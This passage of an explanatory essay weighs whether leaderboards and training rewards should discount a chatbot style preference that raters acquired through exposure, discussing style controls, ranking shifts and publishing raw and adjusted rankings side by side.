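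The argument for discounting these 8 points is that preference data are supposed to show which answers are good, and the points reflect what raters happened to read for six weeks. If they count, the developer of the most widely used assistant gains votes because people are used to its style, and a rival with a clearer style has to overcome that habit. Training on the votes then strengthens the same style in the next model. People new to chatbots also get answers designed for a taste they don't have. Zilinskas and colleagues raise a related concern, that developers who want a high rank may put effort into conspicuous presentation.

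**One option is to keep the 8 points**, because someone who now enjoys a bulleted answer enjoys it whatever the cause. Almost every preference about writing comes from earlier reading, so it seems arbitrary to discount what people learned from chatbots and keep what they learned from newspapers. The 8 points may also include a skill, such as faster reading. The results still need to reflect the product's mix of users, though. If 70% of users resemble the 62% group and 30% resemble the 54% group, users as a whole would choose the bulleted version about 60% of the time. A rater pool made up entirely of heavy users would overstate how much users like it.

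Discounting is also hard to do properly. The style controls on public leaderboards don't isolate the part of a style preference that came from exposure. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that deciding which factors to remove as confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. The choice can change rankings substantially. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

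Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted order measures capability better, though it may look more plausible to people who already expected GPT-5.3 to lead. When they adjusted their own ranking for formatting, its correlation with each of seven capability benchmarks fell slightly, but each change could be due to chance. A model's average use of formatting had a correlation of 0.60 with its unadjusted rating. This could be because formatting swayed voters or because better models organised their answers better.

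Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment removes. The distance between a model's two positions shows how much its rank depends on presentation, and readers can decide which ranking suits their purpose. The drawback is that a company can advertise whichever rank is higher, so the site should choose the adjustment before it sees the results.

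Reporting both is the best policy for a leaderboard, but training requires a single reward for each answer. The outcome task is a better guide to setting that reward than the origin of the taste. If people make more mistakes with the style they have come to prefer, the developer has good reason to discount the preference. If they do equally well with either version, the developer can keep the 8 points for users who have acquired the taste and let newcomers start with plain answers.
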